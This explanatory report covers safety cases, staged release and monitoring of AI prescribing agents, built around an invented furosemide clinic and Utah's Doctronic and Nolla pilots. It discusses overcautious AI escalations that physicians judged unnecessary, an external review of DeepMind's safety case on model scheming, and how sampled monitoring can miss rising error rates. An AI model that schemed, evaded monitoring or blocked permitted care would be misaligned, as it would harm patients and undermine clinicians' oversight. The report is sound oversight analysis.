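| The swelling is part of an emergency | Fixed triggers send the patient to urgent care | 200 scripted emergencies in everyday language | The agent misses one |
| The agent overlooks a patient who needs more furosemide | Separate software lists patients who are gaining weight | A blinded panel reviews 300 patients without a proposal | Serious omissions are more common than in current care |
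| The clinician approves a wrong dose | Review against dated, linked evidence | Planted errors, review times and practice refusals | Reviewers miss too many errors, run out of time or can't stop an order |

A single failure disproves some of these claims, because the software is supposed to make that failure impossible. Even three hundred successful blocks wouldn't prove that the rule has no bug. Other claims concern what patients and staff do, so the clinic has to accept a few failures and decide beforehand how many.

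Some risk remains even if every test goes well. For example, a patient may forget to mention ibuprofen. If errors occurred at the permitted rate across all 500 monthly dose increases, two patients a month would still get a seriously wrong dose. By signing, the medical director accepts that risk for the furosemide increases, so the figure should appear on the signature page.

### When the control is a clinician

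Many risk assessments state that "a clinician reviews it" as if this needed no proof. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the US medical informatics association AMIA, calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined". Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* argues that manufacturers use the clinician to shift risk from their products to users. Manufacturers' documents often leave unclear whether clinicians may rely on the output or should first judge the case themselves. Hardian, which advises device makers, wants them to claim, with enough evidence, that clinicians can rely on the output. That may suit its clients, but an explicit claim is easier to test than a vague one about review.

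The clinic's reviewers meet the pass mark for early use if they catch 30 of 50 planted errors. But with so small a sample, their true catch rate could be low enough that about 0.5 percent of cases end in a serious error, which is above the limit. To show with 95 percent confidence that the catch rate is above 60 percent, they would have to catch at least 37 of the 50.

The case also fails on workload, before anyone reviews a dose. By the clinic's own estimate, a normal day's proposals and phone calls would take 64 minutes, but it set aside only an hour. Liu and Liu say that when demand exceeds capacity, a hospital should narrow what the agent may do or strengthen supervision, not suppress safety alerts. The clinic could set aside another 15 minutes a day or stop the agent from proposing the least urgent changes.

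The clinic must also show that reviewers can intervene. In a drill, a clinician refuses an order, pauses the agent and takes over a patient halfway through the three days. The clinic times how long the clinician takes to find the current dose and the tests still due. Following Liu and Liu, the clinic counts the takeover as complete only when the clinician has understood the situation and accepted responsibility, because opening an alert proves neither. The clinic should repeat the drill with someone who has never met the patient, because the clinician on duty at the weekend will probably not know the patient.

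Reviewers need to know the agent's weaknesses too. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a clinician who doesn't know that a diabetes system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If the developer has found such a pattern, the safety case should show how reviewers learn about it.

### Evidence for three levels of permission

The clinic needs different evidence if it gives the agent less authority over doses, or more:

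| | Drafting (A1) | Acting after approval (A2) | Acting alone within limits (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Suggest a dose in a note | Prepare an order for a clinician to release | Send the order for patients within written limits |
| Agent's serious errors | Measured on 1,000 recorded cases | Below 0.75 percent: at most five in 1,400 live proposals | Below 0.4 percent: at most five in about 2,630 live proposals |
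| People | Clinicians check the record instead of copying the draft | Catch rate, workload and power to refuse | Staff answer escalations in time and can take over |
| Recovery | The clinic can trace each draft and edit | A clinician can withdraw an order before the patient takes the tablets | Follow-up tests reveal harm while clinicians can still treat it |
| Grounds for removing the permission | Clinicians often copy wrong drafts | Reviewers miss too many planted errors | The agent acts outside its limits, or a takeover fails |

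At A3, no one reviews the order, so the agent must make fewer errors and the clinic must find harm soon enough to treat it.

The clinic could make an A3 claim easier to support by limiting it to some patients. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI act autonomously for a subset of patients and support clinicians with the rest. The clinic might begin with patients who have had normal potassium results for a year and have tolerated the same increase before. It would still need about 2,630 proposals for patients in that group, which could take years to collect.

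The safety case should describe in words what the agent is allowed to do, because labels such as A2 mean different things in different papers. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, an A1 agent produces drafts that need sign-off, while an A2 agent can take some bounded actions and needs explicit human authorisation only for the sensitive ones. A vendor using those labels could call an agent A2 even though part of its work would be A3 on Liu and Liu's scale.

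### Paperwork and arguments made backwards

Critics object that safety cases turn into what safety engineers call "paper safety", paperwork that approves what an organisation has already decided to do. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

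Health software has similar problems. In *Comment*, Mawson (2026), a clinical safety officer, describes tick-box compliance among developers and the organisations that install their products. Healthcare in Europe's *From bricks to clicks* (2026) reports an expert's warning that the NHS's digital plans lack suitable safety architecture and could spread harm on an unprecedented scale.

A related objection is that a team told to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to conclude that it is. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case guides what evidence developers collect from the start of development. In their example, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and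 testing is only part of the argument. Their reply is convincing when the safety case begins early, but Greenblatt's worry is justified when a vendor writes it in the month before launch.

The clinic can reduce the problem by writing down and dating its claim, and the results that would defeat it, before testing begins. It can also record each objection on a form like the one in *Defeater Cards* (2026), which has fields for the claim affected, the severity, the reviewers and the remaining risk. Giving each objection its own number and status makes it harder to drop without anyone noticing.

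Independent reviewers can find faults that the team overlooked. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). The reviewers found unresolved objections and no explanation of why the test results were sound enough to support the comparison with humans. They also found that the main claim covered severe harm of every kind, although the argument dealt only with scheming. The clinic would make the same mistake if it called its agent "safe for heart failure patients" when its evidence covered only three-day furosemide increases.

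The outside physician and engineer also need access to the agent, its logs and the nurses who use it, and they should run cases of their own, because a reviewer who only reads the document can't easily find a hazard that nobody wrote down. The clinic should pay them the same whatever they conclude. If the medical director signs despite an unresolved objection, the director should explain why in writing.

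It is still uncertain whether safety cases reduce harm in hospitals. NHS England credits its standards with helping organisations find and reduce clinical risks, but offers no comparison with hospitals that worked without them. The clinic can at least count how often a safety case leads it to refuse, narrow or delay a permission. If that never happens over several years and many requests, the reviews are probably a formality.

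## Releasing the agent in stages and monitoring it

A medical director signs a safety case based on tests with a limited number of patients. Releasing the agent in stages lets the clinic keep collecting evidence while patients use it. Clinicians approve every action at first, then review actions afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Utah has been trying this since January 2026, when the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there. The state waived the rules that would have forbidden it, and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

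### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the heading. The AI could at first renew 192 drugs, by the count in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Furosemide is one of them, so suppose the woman from the invented clinic lives in Utah and is running out of her usual 40 mg tablets:

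1. She creates an account, and an outside service verifies her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity. If it can't, it tells her that it is unable to help.
3. The software looks up her latest prescription through Surescripts, a US electronic prescribing network. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, a clinician takes over the case.
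4. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, symptoms, allergies, recent illness, and her other medicines and supplements. It also asks whether she has had the blood tests she needs.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.
6. The renewal goes to her pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

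The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. These limits remove many of the ways an agent could do harm. Step 4 is the weak point because the agreement has the AI ask about blood tests but doesn't require it to fetch the results. The woman could truthfully say she had a test last week, and nobody would see that her potassium was dangerously low.

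In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should require access to the record held by the patient's regular provider. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, lists better record access and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

In its proposal, Doctronic cited as evidence a company study of 500 urgent care consultations by video or chat. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of them, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2 percent. But diagnosing a new complaint differs from deciding whether a drug someone has taken for years is still safe, so the pilot's first phase had to supply most of the evidence on renewals.

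### The three phases

| Phase | Patients in the signed agreement | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterwards |

A human is in the loop only in phase one. From phase two the AI works at A3, and although every prescription carries a physician's name, that physician may not see the case until the patient already has the tablets. Some press accounts differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, for instance, describes phase two as a check on 10 percent of cases.

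The state has since changed the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office still has to approve the move. The state also removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. Flecainide can cause fatal heart rhythms in people with damaged hearts, so a prescription that was safe last year could be dangerous to renew after a heart attack.

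Counting by group is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets no longer count towards the total for blood thinners. But the groups may still be too broad. If they match the classes in Doctronic's list, furosemide shares a group with cholesterol drugs such as atorvastatin. Suppose only 10 of the 250 renewals in that group are for furosemide. An AI that got one in five furosemide renewals wrong would have about an 11 percent chance of getting all ten right.

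The agreement lists several benchmarks for phase one, including how often physicians agree with the AI and what share of eligible requests the AI approves, but it sets no pass marks. The approval share is an odd benchmark without a target, since a company could raise it by making the AI less cautious.

### The first five months

The state published results in May. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out like this:

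- The AI recommended 720 for renewal (72 percent). The first physician agreed with about 655 of these (91 percent) and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 65.
- A second physician looked at those 65 and accepted about 43. Counting approval by either physician raises agreement to 97 percent and leaves about 22 renewals that neither accepted.
- The AI escalated 280. Physicians judged about 193 of these escalations right (69 percent) and the other 87 overly cautious.

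The 97 percent figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also read the 655 and questioned 5 percent of them, at least one physician would have questioned about 14 percent of the AI's recommendations. The 91 percent figure is the better guide, but its precision is unknown without the number of cases. With 200 recommendations, for example, the true rate could plausibly be between 86 and 94 percent.

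According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so the AI is unlikely to have been doing badly overall. But this agreement is weak evidence about serious errors, for the same reason that agreement between two cardiologists is a poor test of a furosemide dose.

The risk ratings are more useful. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that Doctronic had rated every disagreement between the AI and a physician as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. It has started an independent evaluation, but as of late October the office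 had published no findings in its FAQ.

### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said the Board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years.

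The state refused a day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was approving every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It denied any financial interest in the outcome, complained that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting, and invited the Board to review the pilot's data.

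The state's main argument, that a physician approves everything, applies only to phase one, and the Board was objecting to what the AI would do later. Still, suspending phase one would have protected few patients, because it already has full review. The Board also compared the AI with a physician who carefully reassesses each patient. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If most refills in Utah happen that way, the AI's questions may be more thorough than current care, but the pilot has no comparison group to test this.

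The Board had a stronger case when it complained that it had not been consulted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the Board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking personally, said the message from the state had been "no, you don't have a say in it". The programme's five overseers were AI specialists, and none was a doctor. The state has largely given way on this point. It now has a joint working group with the Board, takes new proposals to it, and has an advisory group that includes physicians and a pharmacist.

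The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the Board in June to express concern about the pilot and urge it to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight. The state's changes, which include outside validation of Doctronic's data and clearer terms on liability, partly meet these requests. But phase two still removes a physician's approval before the patient gets the drug, so no safeguard added to the later phases will satisfy someone who thinks that approval is essential.

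Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, raised two other problems in JAMA Health Forum, according to TechTarget. One was that the contract left Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear. The state's FAQ says that patients keep all their legal remedies, that companies must be insured, and that the licensing standards for the responsible physicians are unchanged. That last claim seems to conflict with the Doctronic agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber of the AI's renewals.

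Mello's other worry was scope creep, in which a vendor makes large changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. In the five-month results, physicians found 87 of the AI's escalations too cautious, and Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could therefore "tune the system" to approve more. This could become a case of scope creep. If tuning turned all 87 into approvals but also let through 10 of the 193 cases that the AI was right to escalate, the AI would wrongly approve 10 more requests in every 1,000, and the earlier agreement rate would not include any of them. The state says it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution.

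### Acne and the newer pilots

Utah has kept expanding the programme. A second company, Legion Health, is allowed to renew psychiatric medicines, and its AI must hand over any patient who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidality or mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth. The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

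The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because Nolla Health's AI diagnoses the patient and issues a first prescription. It may prescribe only mild skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Someone who gets the wrong cream will usually have irritated skin or acne that doesn't improve, so this is a sensible place to try A3.

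*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a release in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The office's FAQ describes the stages differently, with two independent physicians approving each prescription at first. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time across hundreds of cases and miss none of the conditions that should stop it. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10 percent of cases each month.

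How the state counts agreement could determine whether an AI passes. Doctronic's AI would fail a 95 percent test if only the first reviewer's opinion counted, but would pass if either reviewer's approval were enough. The measured rate will also be imprecise if there are few patients. If physicians agreed with Nolla's AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 89 percent.

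Nolla's AI is already prescribing for some patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Its term runs for 12 months from launch. Doctronic's 12-month term expired in October. In July, Doctronic's physicians were still approving every renewal, and the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. As of late October, the office had yet to decide on any continuation, according to the state's FAQ.

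### What a few hundred patients can show about rare harm

By the rule of three, 250 patients without a serious error would show only that the error rate is below 1.2 percent, and 1,250 would lower that bound to 0.24 percent. For Nolla, the bound would be 3 percent after 100 patients and 0.6 percent after 500. Bounds like these may be low enough for acne cream, but they are too high for the blood thinners on Doctronic's list, because an unsafe renewal could cause a fatal bleed.

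Suppose one renewal in 1,000 did serious harm. The chance of seeing no serious harm would be 78 percent among the first 250 patients, and still 29 percent among 1,250. If the AI then handled 100,000 renewals a year, it would seriously harm about 100 people a year.

The absence of serious incidents in phase one is also limited evidence that the AI is safe without a physician, because a physician could stop each bad renewal before it reached the patient. To decide whether to drop the physician approval requirement, the state needs to know how many dangerous renewals the physicians stopped. Doctronic's risk ratings are a start, but they leave out any dangerous renewal that both the AI and the physician approved.

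Staged release is still useful. Fully reviewing a few hundred cases can reveal that an AI is wrong 5 percent of the time before it reaches the many more patients in phase three. Lapsed prescriptions also do harm, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. But the early phases can't rule out rare harm, so the later ones depend on monitoring that would detect it.

### What a monthly sample misses

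Suppose the invented clinic, after a staged release of its own, moves renewals of unchanged prescriptions from A2 to A3. The agent handles 1,000 renewals a month, and a physician checks 100 of them at random, the top of the range in Doctronic's agreement. Normally 1 percent of renewals are wrong, so the sample contains one error on average.

Then the error rate rises to 3 percent, or 30 wrong renewals a month instead of 10. The chance that a sample of 100 contains no errors is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and the chance that it contains exactly one is 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹, or about 15 percent. The physician would therefore have about a 19 percent chance of seeing at most one error, which would look like an ordinary month. If the physician checked only 50 renewals, the bottom of the range, that chance would be about 56 percent.

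The clinic also has to decide how many errors should raise an alarm:

| Alarm if the sample of 100 contains | Chance of a false alarm in a month at 1% | Chance of an alarm in a month at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more errors | 26% | 81% |
| Three or more errors | 8% | 58% |
| Four or more errors | 2% | 35% |

If the alarm went off at two errors, the clinic would investigate about three false alarms a year, and people would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. Raising the threshold to four would usually leave a tripled error rate undetected for months.

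A second, larger sample helps. If the first sample contains three errors, the clinic could check another 300 renewals from the same month and return to full review if those contain seven or more errors. The second sample would reach seven about 3 percent of the time at the normal error rate, and about 80 percent of the time if the rate had risen to 3 percent. The two steps together would still detect the rise in just under half of all months, so the fault would last about two months on average and cause some 40 extra errors.

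Serious errors are rarer, so they are even harder to find. If they rose from 0.1 to 0.5 percent of renewals, a random sample of 100 would still contain none 61 percent of the time. The clinic should therefore also review the riskiest renewals, such as spironolactone for patients over 80, and keep those results separate from the random sample. Reviewing the riskiest renewals finds more errors, but it can't show how common errors are overall.

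### Incident reports and drift

Incident reports can reveal harm that the sample misses, because they cover every patient. Utah requires the companies running the acne and physical therapy pilots to report a severe adverse event, a critical failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Doctronic's looser agreement requires the company to report complaints and any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", with no deadline beyond its monthly report.

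Problems with the agent may go unnoticed, because doctors who treat the patient at another hospital may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. Labelling the renewals for pharmacists helps, since a pharmacist who sees several odd ones can connect them. The invented clinic could also check each week whether patients with a recent renewal have been admitted to hospital, so that it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the agent.

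Both reports and samples reveal errors only after the agent has made them. Drift, a gradual change in the patients, the data or the agent's behaviour, often shows up earlier in numbers that can be collected without clinical judgement, such as how often the agent escalates, how often a blood result is missing, and which doses it proposes. Suppose an agent normally escalates 28 percent of requests, as Doctronic's did. In a week with 250 requests, it should escalate about 70. If it escalates only 50, something has probably changed, because a count that low would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The clinic would see this within a week, whereas the error sample could take months to show it.

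Such a change is worth investigating, though it may be harmless. For example, a new laboratory link may mean that fewer results are missing, so the agent has less reason to escalate. The clinic should also keep separate figures for groups such as patients with kidney disease. Utah's slides list checks for drift and bias over a model's whole life as one possible basis for future regulation.

### Approving updates and undoing them

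A new version of the model can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. Doctronic's agreement describes continuously improving the AI by feeding patient outcomes back into its training. Changes to the proposal need written approval, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, requires every party to sign them. But Doctronic's proposal names no model or version, so the company could arguably replace its language model without amending the proposal. The agreement doesn't require the count of 250 to restart after such a replacement.

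The invented clinic's contract should therefore require notice of every change. The clinic's software should check which version is running and stop the agent if that version isn't approved. How much testing a change needs depends on what it could affect. New wording for an appointment reminder needs only a quick read. If the cardiologist edits a rule, the clinic should rerun the recorded cases that involve it. A new language model could alter anything from how the agent understands "up four" to how often it escalates, so it has to pass all the recorded cases and a short silent trial.

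After that, the clinic could give the new version to one patient in ten, with a clinician approving each renewal, and keep the old version for everyone else. Comparing the two versions over the same period is better than comparing this month with last month, because a heatwave or a holiday would affect both equally.

The clinic also needs to be able to return to the previous version of the agent. It should save the old model, prompts and rules together, because nobody has tested the old model with the new rules. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, the clinic's own staff have to take over the agent's work.

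Switching back to the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. Suppose the new version stopped asking about ibuprofen, and the clinic noticed after two weeks. The agent would have renewed nearly 500 prescriptions by then. Someone would have to find and phone the patients taking furosemide, lisinopril and other drugs that can harm the kidneys when combined with ibuprofen. That is practical only if the log recorded which version handled each renewal.

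### When to return to full review

The clinic should choose its triggers before the agent starts working alone, when nobody yet has savings to protect. For renewals, it might choose these:

| What happens | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| The monthly sample of 100 contains three errors | A physician checks 300 more within a week, and full review returns if seven or more are wrong |
| A renewal may have put a patient in hospital | Clinicians approve every renewal of that drug until they know the cause |
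| The agent renews a drug outside its permitted list | The agent stops, because the software should have made this impossible |
| The weekly escalation rate falls by a quarter | Someone looks for the cause the same day, and full review returns if they find none |
| The vendor changes the language model | Clinicians approve every renewal by the new version until it has passed the same tests as the old one |
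| Physicians fall behind with the monthly sample | Full review returns for the riskiest drugs until they catch up |

A pause for one drug is easier to order than a pause for everything, so people are more likely to order it early. The person who can order it shouldn't need approval from the manager who promised savings. The agent should get its A3 permission back only after the clinic has found the fault, corrected it and tested the corrected version, even if a week has passed without problems.

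Returning to full review also takes staff. A thousand renewals a month is about 48 per working day, which takes a clinician 48 minutes at a minute each, not counting phone calls. A clinic that reassigns that time once the agent acts alone may be unable to resume reviewing every renewal, and will then be tempted to explain the alarm away. The clinic should name the people who would take over the reviews and have them practise twice a year. If a backlog still builds up, they should start with the patients whose tablets will run out first.
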